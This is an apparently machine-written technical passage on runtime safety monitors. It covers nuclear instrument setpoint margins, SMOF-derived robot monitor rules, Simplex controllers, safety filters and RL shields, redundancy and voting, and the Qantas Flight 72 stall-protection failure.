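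### The 95/95 criterion

The calculation is only as reliable as the error figures used in it. In its 2021 guide, the NRC endorses a 2018 industry standard that requires each random error figure to meet the 95/95 criterion. This means engineers must be 95 per cent confident that the figure covers at least 95 per cent of all errors of that kind.

The confidence requirement exists because engineers estimate errors from a limited number of measurements, and a small sample may understate how large the errors are. For errors that follow a bell curve, a band of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the average covers 95 per cent of them if the standard deviation is known exactly. If engineers have estimated it from 100 measurements, the band must extend to about 2.2 standard deviations, and with only 10 measurements, to about 3.4. A manufacturer can therefore justify a smaller allowance by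 testing more instruments.

Sometimes there are too few data for such an estimate. Southern Nuclear, a plant operator, raised this problem in the comments that Hutchins submitted, and NuScale gave the example of tests for earthquakes and accident conditions, which typically produce few observations. The standard then requires engineers to choose a bounding value, one they can argue the error will not exceed, and to document their reasons. They treat this value in the calculation as though it met the 95/95 criterion. This is sensible, but the final result can appear to have more statistical support than it does.

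The criterion still leaves up to 5 per cent of errors outside the band. The NRC accepts this because it applies the criterion to each channel separately, and a reactor has redundant channels.

### Drift and periodic testing

Drift, a gradual change in an instrument's output unrelated to what it is measuring, can move a setpoint past its permitted limit without anyone noticing. According to an early edition of the NRC's guide, which a commenter cited in 2020, such drift was the most frequent abnormal occurrence that US operators reported between January 1972 and June 1973. The NRC's *Issue 3* records that drift beyond the limits accounted for 10 per cent of all event reports operators filed from 1976 to 1978, an average of 258 a year. ISA developed its setpoint standard in the mid-1970s in response to reports of this kind.

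The NRC nevertheless judged the safety significance to be very small, partly because pressures and temperatures change quickly in a serious accident. If pressure is rising at 100 psi per second, a setpoint drift of 10 psi delays the trip by only a tenth of a second. The NRC also pointed out that plants have redundant instruments and test them regularly. Redundancy is a weaker argument, as the NRC recognised, because identical instruments under the same conditions do not drift independently. The review that raised the issue did not report how often redundant channels had drifted at the same time.

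Periodic testing limits how far drift can go. Technicians find the value at which the channel now trips, called the as-found value, and compare it with the earlier setting. Arnholt calculates the acceptable change by combining only the errors that would show up in such a test, leaving out environmental error because the test takes place in normal conditions. This gives an as-found tolerance of 15.1 psi, so a channel set to 960.6 psig may trip at up to 975.7 psig. If it trips above that, engineers have to evaluate whether it is still fit for use. Because 975.7 psig is 39.9 psi below the limiting setpoint, the test can reveal a fault well before the fault uses up the allowance for instrument error.

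The NRC also wants engineers to investigate a large setpoint change in the safe direction. A setpoint that has dropped by 30 psi would trip the reactor early, which is harmless in itself, but the drop may mean the instrument is failing.

When engineers calculate the setpoint, it is safer to overestimate drift, because this increases the margin. For the as-found tolerance, it is safer to underestimate drift, because a wide tolerance could hide a faulty instrument, although a very narrow one would flag healthy instruments. An unissued 2015 staff draft, which the NRC later released among its *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*, proposed a tolerance that would flag 5 per cent of healthy instruments.

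A related disagreement is over how to estimate drift across long intervals between tests. Suppose a manufacturer specifies drift of 0.25 per cent of span over six months, and the plant calibrates the instrument every 24 months. If the instrument drifts steadily in one direction, the total is 1 per cent. If the drift in each six-month period is independent, the square-root method gives 0.5 per cent. The NRC's 2014 draft would have required the larger figure. Duke Energy, another plant operator, objected that this could produce unrealistically large allowances and hide faults during testing. The right figure depends on how the particular instrument drifts, and past calibration records are the best evidence of that.

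### The dispute over 2.5 per cent

The same draft, the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), started a longer argument about how certain a timely trip has to be. A 95 per cent band leaves 5 per cent of errors outside it. If errors are equally likely in either direction, half of these make the channel trip early, which does not endanger the analytical limit, and the other half, 2.5 per cent of all errors, make it trip too late. Placing the setpoint a full band below the analytical limit therefore gives a 97.5 per cent chance of a timely trip.

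Hutchins, writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, objected that the NRC had long accepted a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the analytical limit. That standard requires a setpoint only 1.645 standard deviations below the limit, instead of about 2. The reactor supplier GE Hitachi (GEH) also read the draft as requiring a 97.5 per cent chance of a timely trip. It argued that the stricter figure would not significantly raise that chance but could significantly increase spurious trips.

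The NRC never finalised the draft. ISA's standards committee, which included representatives of GEH, revised the industry standard, and the NRC endorsed the new version without exceptions. When commenters raised the objection again in 2020, the NRC made no changes, replying that the committee had already addressed it. The NRC did not say in its reply which percentage was correct. The main author of the abandoned draft formally disagreed with two aspects of the new guide, but the NRC did not change it.

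For the mPower channel, using 1.645 standard deviations reduces the allowance by 5.6 psi, from 31.4 to 25.8 psi. That is small compared with the discretionary margin of 55 psi. The dispute matters more for channels that have to trip close to normal operation, where there is little or no discretionary margin.

### Where the method fails

The nominal setpoint in the example is 86.4 psi below the analytical limit. If 31.4 psi represents two standard deviations and the errors follow a bell curve, instrument error would make the channel trip too late about once in 50 million times. That figure is unreliable because the 95/95 criterion concerns the bulk of the errors and gives no information about how large the rest can be. According to the 2015 staff draft, its probabilities cover only measurement uncertainty, and equipment failures and software errors increase the chance of a late trip. A numerical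 overflow, where a result is too large for the computer to store, can make a reading wrong by almost any amount. One commenter on the later draft linked this type of error to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket.

The square-root method also fails when errors share a cause. Suppose heat in the instrument room both distorts the transmitter's reading and speeds up its drift. The two largest errors in the example would then tend to occur together, so engineers would have to add them before squaring. The allowance would rise from 31.4 to 41.7 psi, and the limiting setpoint would fall to 1005.3 psig. Engineers can correct for this only if they know about the connection. Arnholt's example assumes there is none, and NuScale asked the NRC to require only a check for known connections, not a formal proof of independence.

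Some errors do not follow a bell curve. Arnholt treats these like biases and adds them at full size in the worse direction, which is safe as long as their maximum size is known. For some quantities, such as a neural network's score for how dangerous a situation looks, nobody knows the maximum error. The score has no true value to calibrate it against, so designers have to set its threshold from examples.

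## What does the monitor do when the warning threshold is crossed?

The monitor in the first example had one rule, to brake above 2 metres per second. A working robot faces several hazards, and an intervention that removes one can create another or prevent the robot from doing its job. Designers have to decide which intervention each warning state triggers, how forcefully the monitor should act, and when it should return control to the main controller.

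### From hazards to invariants

SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework developed at LAAS-CNRS, is a method for deriving these rules. It starts with a hazard analysis. Masson applied it to a prototype robot from the French company Sterela that measures the brightness of airport runway lights, work that people normally do between about 1 and 4 in the morning. An operator at the far end of the dark runway, who cannot see the robot, supervises it with a tablet as it drives.

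The analysts describe the robot's missions as sequences of messages and conditions, and apply a fixed list of guide words to each. For example, the message "load map" and the guide word "other than" give the deviation "the operator loads the wrong map", which could send the robot through a prohibited area. They examined 1,623 deviations, generated from 47 messages and 24 conditions. They interpreted 226 of them as concrete events and gave 97 of those a severity above zero. From these, they identified ten hazards.

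The monitor covers only four of the ten hazards: dangerous speed, entry into a prohibited zone, collision with an obstacle, and failure to clear the runway for an emergency landing. Operating rules cover five others, such as the risk that the runway is still open to aircraft. The last, debris falling on the runway, is a matter for the robot's mechanical design.

In the emergency landing example, the choice of invariant determines what engineers must guarantee. The first idea was for the robot to drive itself off the runway. Engineers would then have had to guarantee its navigation, sensors, actuators and battery, and the robot cannot measure its battery charge precisely. Masson proposed that the operator fetch the robot instead, which is possible as long as the operator knows where it is. The invariant became "the robot must not move while communication is down", which a monitor can enforce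 by bringing the robot to a full stop as soon as it loses contact.

### Searching for the rules

Engineers next build a small model for each invariant. The speed model has the three bands from the first example: 0 (safe), 1 (warning) and 2 (catastrophic).

An intervention prevents some of the state changes the system could otherwise make, and engineers describe it by its effect and its preconditions. The brake's effect is to keep the speed from rising to a higher band. Its precondition, for the reason given earlier, is that the speed was in band 0 just before the brake came on. A precondition can also concern the present state. For example, a lock that keeps an arm folded works only if the arm is already folded.

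The model checker NuSMV then helps search for a strategy that assigns interventions to warning states. The strategy must be safe, meaning that no path leads to a catastrophic state, and universally permissive, meaning that the system can still get from every non-catastrophic state to every other.

The speed model has one warning state, band 1, and one intervention, braking, so there are only two possible strategies. Doing nothing in band 1 is unsafe. SMOF returns braking as the only solution because it meets both requirements: it is safe, and the robot can still move from band 0 to band 1 and back.

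The number of possible strategies grows very quickly with the number of interventions and warning states. With two interventions and 16 warning states, there are 2³², or more than 4 billion. SMOF avoids checking them all by building strategies step by step and abandoning any partial strategy that is clearly not worth pursuing.

### When the safe rule strands the robot

The invariant for prohibited zones has a less satisfactory solution. The model has three distances from the zone (far, near and inside) and two speeds (stationary and moving), and the distance cannot change while the robot is stationary. The only intervention is a full stop, which works if the robot has just gone from far to near.

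Stopping the robot whenever it is near the zone keeps it out, but a stopped robot stays near the zone, so the monitor keeps it stopped indefinitely. The robot can never return to "far", which violates universal permissiveness. Without the full stop, the robot can drive into the zone. No rule is both safe and universally permissive, so SMOF returns no solution.

Masson therefore weakened the second requirement to simple permissiveness, which requires only that the robot can reach each non-catastrophic state from its initial state. The full stop meets this requirement because the robot starts far away and can drive until it is near the zone. In practice, someone has to move the robot back to a permitted area and restart it after each stop.

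Simple permissiveness is a crude test because it accepts both a strategy that rules out one unimportant state after an intervention and one that leaves the robot permanently immobile. Masson instead proposes specifying the functions the robot needs and requiring only the corresponding states to stay reachable.

Another solution is to give the monitor a new intervention. Masson also reviewed a Kuka factory robot that, like the mobile robot described earlier, must not drive fast with its arm extended. Without a way to lock the arm, the monitor would have to keep the robot from ever driving fast, even with the arm folded. But a new intervention can be expensive because it needs a reliable actuator or software. If the robot never needs to drive fast, the brake is enough.

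The Kuka robot also carries open boxes, which it must not tilt too far. At first the monitor could only stop the arm from rotating, and no strategy was safe because the gripper could already be tilted when it closed on a box. One option was to weaken the invariant and allow tilting in the storage area, where parts would fall only a short distance. The other was to add a lock that keeps the gripper from closing while tilted. The lock is preferable because it preserves the original invariant.

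### Working inside the warning band

The runway robot also has to work very close to obstacles. Its light sensor sticks out to one side and passes 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps, and the robot must not hit them. If the robot came to a full stop whenever an obstacle was close, it would be safe but could never measure a lamp.

The solution required a third laser scanner and a new intervention. The scanner, mounted on the arm that holds the light sensor, distinguishes low obstacles such as lamps from tall ones such as people. The monitor now stops the robot when a tall obstacle is close. When a low one is close, it uses the new intervention, which prevents the robot from turning right, towards the lamps. The monitor therefore intervenes the whole time the robot is measuring lamps without interrupting the work, so the number of interventions would be a poor measure of its permissiveness.

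SMOF found this strategy in a simplified model with one point-sized obstacle and 16 warning states. A more realistic model divided the robot's surroundings into five zones and had 94 warning states. For this model, the thorough search could not finish in a realistic time, and a faster search that may miss solutions ended after four minutes without finding one. Masson then entered the strategy from the simplified model by hand, and NuSMV confirmed that it was safe and universally permissive. Checking a strategy is much easier than finding one. The result still depends on the model's assumptions, for example that low obstacles never move.

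### Conflicts between rules

Rules that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Masson gives the example of a car that must brake when it is too close to the car in front and speed up when the car behind is too close. In dense traffic, both rules can apply at once.

SMOF derives the rules for each invariant separately, so engineers then have to check them together. They merge the models and list the interventions that must never coincide, and NuSMV checks whether any of these combinations can occur. They also recheck permissiveness, because an intervention for one invariant may make states in another model unreachable. The rules for the runway robot's four invariants passed.

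Hobbs and colleagues compare two ways for a monitor to resolve any remaining conflict when an aircraft must avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. In a modular design, each hazard has its own monitor and recovery manoeuvre, and a separate component deals with the most critical threat first, as a pilot would. Engineers can verify and upgrade each part separately. But the aircraft may enter a no-fly zone while it avoids the ground, even if another manoeuvre would have avoided both.

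An integrated design handles the hazards together. If two aircraft are on a collision course close to the ground, the monitor chooses from the manoeuvres that avoid both the other aircraft and the ground. This gives better solutions but takes much more time and money to develop.

Sometimes the monitor should not intervene. Auto GCAS, for example, must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, because an abrupt manoeuvre could damage both aircraft while they are connected. Designers can add an interlock monitor that blocks the intervention in such conditions.

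### Switching to a backup controller

One fixed action, such as braking, may not be enough to keep a fast-moving machine safe, so the Simplex architecture gives control to a complete backup controller. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues call a state recoverable if the backup controller can take over in that state and keep the system safe from then on. The recoverable states are the safe set for that backup controller.

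Like the monitor in the wall example, a Simplex monitor looks ahead to the next check. It leaves the main controller in charge only if the system is certain to stay safe through that check and to be in a recoverable state when it happens.

If the system starts in a recoverable state, the backup controller always takes over in a state it can handle, no matter how badly the main controller behaves. But Yang and colleagues assume that the hardware works.

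*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) applied Simplex to a surveillance drone. The main controller flew a short course in 10 seconds on average but could hit obstacles, while the backup controller took 24 seconds. With a monitor switching between them, the drone took 14 seconds, so it kept most of the main controller's speed advantage.

Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight over about 1,500 kilometres. The backup controller took control 109 times to avoid a potential failure, and the main controller was in charge more than 96 per cent of the time. There were also 34 crashes, or about one every three hours. In each crash, the monitor had selected the backup controller, but the computer did not run it in time. The safety proof depends on the backup controller running on schedule, which an ordinary operating system does not guarantee. The researchers believed that a real-time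 operating system would prevent these crashes, but had not yet tried one.

### Returning control

After an intervention, the monitor needs a rule for when to return control to the main controller. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the triggering condition clears. This can cause chatter, in which control switches rapidly back and forth.

Suppose a faulty program accelerates the robot at 2 m/s², the brake slows it at the same rate, and the monitor checks the speed ten times a second. If we ignore delays in the brake, the speed rises from 2.0 to 2.2 m/s and the brake comes on. A tenth of a second later the speed is back at 2.0 m/s, and the brake releases. The cycle repeats, so the brake comes on five times a second. Hobbs and colleagues note that this rapid switching, called chatter, can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make the ride unpleasant for passengers.

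One remedy for frequent switching is hysteresis, setting the threshold for releasing control below the threshold for intervening. If the brake comes on above 2 metres per second but stays on until the speed falls to 1, it comes on only once every 1.2 seconds. A larger gap makes switching rarer but keeps the main controller disengaged for longer each time.

Desai and colleagues define the gap in terms of time. Their monitor returns control only when the drone is in a "safer" region, from which no command could take it out of the safe region within two checking periods, so the main controller can then keep control for at least one full period. The gap is much larger for the battery. The monitor lands the drone when the remaining charge might soon be too low to land from the greatest height the drone has reached, and returns control only when the charge is above 85 per cent.

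A latched monitor keeps control until a separate release condition is met, such as the end of a fixed period or a decision by a human operator. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Some latched systems return control only after someone supervises a computer reset. Requiring this reset is sensible if the main controller has a lasting fault, because the controller would probably cause the same danger again, but it interrupts work unnecessarily after a brief disturbance such as a gust of wind.

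Mehmood and colleagues chose the unlatched option for their simulated aircraft, so the main controller regains control as soon as a new plan passes the monitor's check.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A safety filter avoids the abrupt switch. It finds the command closest to the main controller's that still keeps the system safe, and if the original command is already safe, it leaves it unchanged. The filter usually minimises the squared difference between the two commands, subject to the control barrier function condition

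d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*).

As before, *h* is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The condition lets *h* fall quickly when the system is far inside the safe set, but only slowly near the edge. On the edge, *h* must not fall at all, which is the check from Nagumo's theorem.

For a vehicle approaching a wall with acceleration *a*, *h* = 2*d* − *v*² changes at a rate of −2*v*(1 + *a*). When the vehicle is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second, *h* is 7. With *α*(*h*) = *h*, the condition is then −6(1 + *a*) ≥ −7, or *a* ≤ 0.17 m/s².

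Suppose the main controller always commands full acceleration, 1 m/s². At 8 metres from the wall, the filter changes the command as follows:

| Speed (m/s) | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Command after filtering (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 1 (unchanged) |
| 3 | 7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3.5 | 3.75 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 (full braking) |

A Simplex monitor checking ten times a second would allow full acceleration at the first three speeds and then brake fully at 4 metres per second. The filter intervenes earlier but more gently. Hobbs and colleagues found the same difference when they simulated both methods on the wall example.

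The function *α* determines how early the filter intervenes. With *α*(*h*) = *h*/2, the filter would already brake at 0.42 m/s² when the vehicle is travelling at 3 m/s. With *α*(*h*) = 3*h*, it would leave the command unchanged at that speed. Both versions brake fully at the edge of the safe set.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a filter for monitors that act at intervals. A number *s* between 0 and 1 sets the largest fraction of *h* that the system may lose in one step. At *s* = 1, the filter only prevents *h* from becoming negative. At *s* = 0.1, *h* can fall by at most 10 per cent per step, so the filter intervenes much earlier.

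A filter can also handle several hazards at once by assigning a condition to each and searching for a command that satisfies them all. This resolves some of the conflicts described above. If no such command exists, the system still needs a backup controller. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists a fallback for failed optimisation among the requirements for a safety filter, along with up-to-date state estimates and justified bounds on their uncertainty.

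Small corrections can also disturb the controller whose commands they change. Many controllers keep a running total of past errors and respond more strongly as it grows. If a filter holds back the command, the error persists and the total keeps growing, so the controller may overshoot once the filter stops intervening. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) identifies this effect, known as integral windup, as a particular problem for aircraft. Engineers tune and certify flight controllers carefully, and filtering a controller's output may require extensive redesign and new validation. The proposed solution is to filter the controller's input instead. The filter adjusts the target the controller follows, and the certified controller computes the commands as usual.

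### Shields for learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, and some errors may be dangerous. A shield is a monitor that prevents the agent from taking unsafe actions during and after training. Shields suit agents that choose from a list of separate actions, such as "left" and "right", because these actions may have no slightly safer version for a filter to find.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that calculates a shield from a model of the agent's environment. For every action in every state, the software computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if this risk is no higher than a chosen threshold. In one example, the threshold is a 5 per cent risk within 15 steps.

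A pre-shield removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe, either with a fixed action such as braking or with the safe action that the agent rates highest. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the pre-shield allows only the actions with the lowest risk.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so small risks can add up. Suppose an agent walks along a slippery cliff edge with a 3 per cent chance of falling at each step, and it could move away at any time. A 5 per cent threshold permits every step, but over ten steps the chance of a fall is about 26 per cent. A 1 per cent threshold would keep the agent away from the edge.

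These probabilities are only as accurate as the model, and Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that building one can take considerable effort. Their 2026 software can also calculate risks in environments with other agents, assuming those agents behave as harmfully as possible. The resulting guarantee holds however the agents behave, but the shield may block actions that would be harmless in practice.

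*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to avoid needing a model in advance by learning one while the agent runs and updating the shield as data arrive. This creates a conflict between safety and exploration, because the shield needs data about unfamiliar actions to estimate their risk, but the agent can collect those data only by trying them.

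### Graded responses

A monitor can try a mild intervention first and keep a stronger one in reserve. Masson describes a proposal by Kane and Koopman (2013) for a monitor that tolerates brief violations of its rules to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. The monitor first requests a soft stop, which the main controller carries out. If the system has not reached a safe state in the expected time, the monitor triggers a hard stop that does not rely on the main controller. The hard stop is essential because the soft stop will not work if the main controller is faulty.

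If the designer wants to prevent any violation, the soft stop needs its own margin. Suppose a vehicle is approaching a wall at 4 metres per second. A soft stop at 0.5 m/s² takes 16 metres, and a hard stop at 1 m/s² takes 8. If the monitor requests the soft stop at 16 metres and the main controller ignores it, the vehicle reaches the 8-metre mark still travelling at 4 metres per second, where an immediate hard stop can only just prevent a collision. The soft stop is gentler on passengers, but the monitor has to intervene twice as far from the wall.

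Other monitors respond to lost information instead of immediate danger. Casimiro and colleagues (2014), also cited by Masson, proposed a monitor that can increase the safety distance when a distance sensor is faulty, so the robot can keep working with more room for error. A monitor can also reduce a robot's autonomy by giving a human operator the tasks the robot can no longer do reliably.

### When stopping is dangerous

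For many robots, the main intervention is to shut down, which can make an injury worse. Masson cites a finding by Malm and colleagues (2010) that most accidents between people and robots involve a robot crushing someone against an object. If the robot then shuts down and holds its position, the person stays trapped. The monitor needs an intervention that frees the person, such as backing the robot away or releasing the force in its joints. A model that treats "stationary" as safe would not reveal this problem, so engineers have to identify it in the hazard analysis.

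The right response also depends on whether the monitor acts before or after the robot touches someone. Before contact, stopping is usually the best way to avoid crushing the person. After contact, the robot has to move again, and moving in the wrong direction would increase the pressure. Unlike a simple emergency stop, the monitor therefore needs to detect whether the robot is touching a person and on which side.

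Most aircraft cannot stop in flight. Arora and colleagues (2015, also described by Masson) calculated a library of emergency trajectories for a helicopter in advance. In an emergency, the monitor selects one, because there is probably not enough time to plan a new route to safety. Engineers then have to certify the component that flies the chosen trajectory, but not the whole flight planner.

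## What makes a monitor independent, and what happens when the monitor itself fails?

A monitor protects against a faulty main controller only if the fault does not disable the monitor too. If both run on the same computer and it freezes, the robot loses both. Designers therefore try to make the monitor independent of the system it monitors. But an independent monitor can still fail, and it may then miss a hazard or create one by intervening when nothing is wrong.

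### Kinds of independence

A monitor can have its own sensors, its own hardware and power supply, its own software written by different people, and its own authority to act. Each protects against a different fault, and a monitor may have only some of them.

*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on an accident to an Airbus A330 airliner, describes a monitor built into each of the aircraft's flight control computers. Each computer has a command channel, which calculates how far to move the control surfaces, and a monitor channel, which repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the two disagree for long enough, another computer takes over.

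| What is separate | Fault it protects against | A330 monitor channel |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | wrong measurement | no: both channels use the same air data units |
| Hardware and power | failed processor or power supply | yes |
| Software and designers | programming mistake | partly: different teams, same specification |
| Authority to act | main controller that does not respond | yes: a lasting disagreement removes the computer from control |

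Channels that share sensors can produce the same wrong result. Suppose the robot with the 3 metres per second limit runs its monitor on a separate computer but has only one speed sensor, which reads 40 per cent low. At 3.2 metres per second the sensor shows 1.92, so the monitor does not brake, even though its computer and program are working correctly and the robot has already crossed the hazard boundary.

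Using separate programming teams has a similar limit. It makes the same coding mistake less likely to appear in both programs, but if the teams' shared specification is wrong, both will implement the error.

Authority is easy to overlook. A monitor limited to Kane and Koopman's soft stop, for example, would have none of its own.

### Built-in and separate monitors

A monitor built into the control channel can read the controller's internal values, including commands that have not yet taken effect, so it can act earlier and make smaller corrections. The A330's computers, for example, limit pitch, bank and speed in the same calculation that turns the pilot's stick movements into commands. A separate monitor usually has only its own measurements and a few blunt interventions, such as cutting the power, but it is simpler to verify and keeps working when the control channel fails.

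The A330's three air data units, which measure quantities such as airspeed and altitude, test themselves and check each other. The ATSB notes that faults are easier to manage when a unit detects them itself, because it can mark its own data as invalid so that other systems can ignore them. On the day of the accident, one unit marked some of its data as invalid but sent false air data marked as valid. Its memory contained no fault messages from the flight. The other two units had a much cruder check, which tested whether certain data from the faulty unit arrived at the right rate. They recorded a fault within seconds, but this check could not show which values were false.

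### Two-out-of-three voting

One way to tolerate a faulty channel is to install three and intervene only if at least two of them call for it. Suppose each channel has a probability of 0.01 of calling for a trip when there is no hazard. The vote gives a false trip if exactly two channels err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

If each channel also has a probability of 0.01 of missing a real hazard, the same calculation applies to misses. Other voting rules reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other:

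| Rule | Probability of a false trip | Probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Any one of three | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| All three | 0.000001 | 0.03 |

The figures for three channels assume that the channels err independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each channel's errors have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a shared power supply or the same mistake in calibration. All three channels are then wrong together with probability 0.001, and so is the vote. Independent errors add about 0.00024, so the vote is wrong with a total probability of about 0.0012. A single channel is wrong about 8 times as often as the vote, compared with 34 times as often when all errors are independent.

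Adding channels does not prevent failures from a common cause. With five channels and a majority of three, independent errors would make the vote fail only about once in 100,000 cases, but the common cause would still make it fail once in 1,000. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, warns that redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power. Similarly, an AI model that monitors another may miss the other's errors if the two had similar training.

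Airbus encountered a common-cause failure during a December 1991 test flight of the A340, the A330's sister aircraft. Both types have three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. One is on the left of the fuselage and two are close together on the right, so both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way when the aircraft slips sideways. On the test flight, the two right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the left-hand one, which was correct.

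The usual remedy is to make the channels differ. The A330 has three primary flight control computers and two secondary ones with different hardware and software. Airbus also installed the computers in separate places and left their clocks unsynchronised, so that they read the sensors at slightly different moments.

### How monitors are checked

A monitor that has stopped working can look like one that has found nothing wrong. One remedy is a heartbeat, a signal the monitor sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. If the signal stops, another component treats the monitor as failed. The air data units' check on how often data arrive works the same way.

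A heartbeat does not show that the data are right, so engineers add reasonableness checks. The simplest is a range check. For example, the A330's air data units accept each other's readings only if airspeed is between 0 and 599 knots and altitude is between −2,000 and 50,000 feet. A consistency check compares measurements that should agree, such as a change in altitude and the rate of climb, and can find a false value within the normal range.

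Some faults, such as a seized brake, appear only when the monitor has to act. Periodic tests are the main way to find them. Suppose a robot's brake seizes once in ten years on average. If technicians test it once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the robot has no working brake about 5 per cent of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 per cent. Tests can also reveal instrument drift, but they may miss intermittent faults. After the A330 accident, investigators tested the faulty air data unit for the effects of temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and found nothing that explained its behaviour.

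The designer also has to decide what the monitor does when data are missing. It can use the last good value for a short time, switch to another sensor, or intervene. A remembered value becomes less accurate as the system moves, so the monitor needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when the limit expires. The A330 had such a rule, but it was flawed.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. Its computers protected it against a stall, in which the wing loses lift because its angle of attack is too high, by lowering the nose if the angle passed a threshold. The pilots could not override them. This protection was a runtime safety monitor built into the control channel.

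At 12:40 local time, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, one of its air data units began to send brief false values, or spikes. The unit had probably labeled the value of one quantity as another. The other two units worked normally throughout the flight.

The computers compared the three angles of attack 25 times a second. If one unit disagreed with the middle value for more than one second, the computers ignored its air data for the rest of the flight. In the meantime, they used the last good angle for 1.2 seconds, then took a fresh reading without first checking whether the units agreed. Airbus had introduced this 1.2-second memory after the 1991 test flight to help fix the problem with the two right-hand sensors.

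These rules failed when two spikes occurred 1.2 seconds apart. The first ended in less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit. The second was present when the memory expired, so the computers averaged its false angle of 50.6 degrees with the correct 2.3 degrees from another unit and got about 26 degrees, far above the normal angle in cruise.

One more check could have caught the error. The computers switched off the stall protection if the angle was outside the range from −10 to 30 degrees. The false reading of 50.6 degrees would have failed this check, but the computers applied it only after averaging, and the resulting 26 degrees was within the range.

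At 12:42:27 the computers moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 10 degrees nose-down. The stall protection contributed 4 degrees, and a related mechanism that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed contributed 6. The captain pulled back on the stick immediately, but it had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft descended 690 feet in 23 seconds. The movement threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

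The monitor channel in the first computer detected a disagreement only because the two channels had read the sensors at slightly different moments. The computer lost control of the elevators, and a second one took over with the same software and the same false data. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, the second computer commanded another, milder one. Further disagreements made the system switch off the stall protection. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

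In its safety assessment, Airbus found that false data could cause such a pitch-down only if two air data units were wrong at once, and put the probability of that below one in a billion per flight hour. It also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the computers could handle them. The unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated, undetected spikes among the possible failures.

The accident was the only known case in 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 4 in 100 million hours. That is within the limit of 1 in 10 million that the certification rules allowed for a failure of this severity, but well above Airbus's own target of 1 in a billion. A single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

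A week after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off an air data unit that showed this kind of fault. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, Airbus then removed the 1.2-second memory and added a check that rejects a unit whose readings oscillate. Qantas had the new software on all its A330s by November 2009.

### Failing towards intervention or inaction

When a monitor loses its data or detects a fault in itself, it can either intervene or leave the main controller alone. The runway robot intervenes by stopping when it loses contact with its operator. The A330 takes the second approach, withdrawing some protections when its computers can no longer provide them reliably.

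The same choice arises in a two-out-of-three vote when one channel stops responding. If the missing channel counts as a vote to trip, either of the other two can trip the system alone. With the earlier figures, the probability of a false trip rises to about 0.02, and the probability of a miss falls to 0.0001. If the missing channel counts as a vote against tripping, both remaining channels must vote to trip, and the two probabilities swap.

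The main argument for intervening when a monitor fails is that the failure can otherwise go unnoticed. A robot that carries on may run unprotected for months, but if it stops, someone has to repair it. The fault may also be a sign that other systems are affected. On Flight 72, the same air data unit supplied the terrain warning system, so the crew had to descend and land without terrain warnings.

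The argument for inaction is that intervening can itself be dangerous, while the main controller is usually working. Flight 72 was not close to a stall, and the protection caused all the harm. Stopping a robot can also be dangerous when it has trapped someone or, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes, when it is balancing or carrying a load.

Failing towards intervention is therefore the better choice when the system has a state it can safely stay in, such as a robot standing still in an empty area. Failing towards inaction makes more sense when the system cannot easily reach such a state and a competent operator can take over. That operator has to know that the protection is gone. The crew of Flight 72 received a message about the loss of protection, but it was one of many, and false stall and overspeed warnings that they could not silence kept distracting them.

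The balance between false interventions and late ones can also change during operation. Above 500 feet, the A330's stall protection acted as soon as the angle of attack exceeded a threshold. Below 500 feet, where a false pitch-down could fly the aircraft into the ground, the angle had to stay above the threshold for two seconds first. Since the computers rejected any unit whose readings differed from the others for more than one second, spikes from a single unit could not trigger the protection below 500 feet. However, the delay also slowed the response to a real stall at a height that leaves little room to recover.

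### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards organisation ASTM International sets out requirements for monitors on aircraft in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM first published the standard in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition, F3269-21, as active. The standard was written for drones, but it may also apply to aircraft with pilots.

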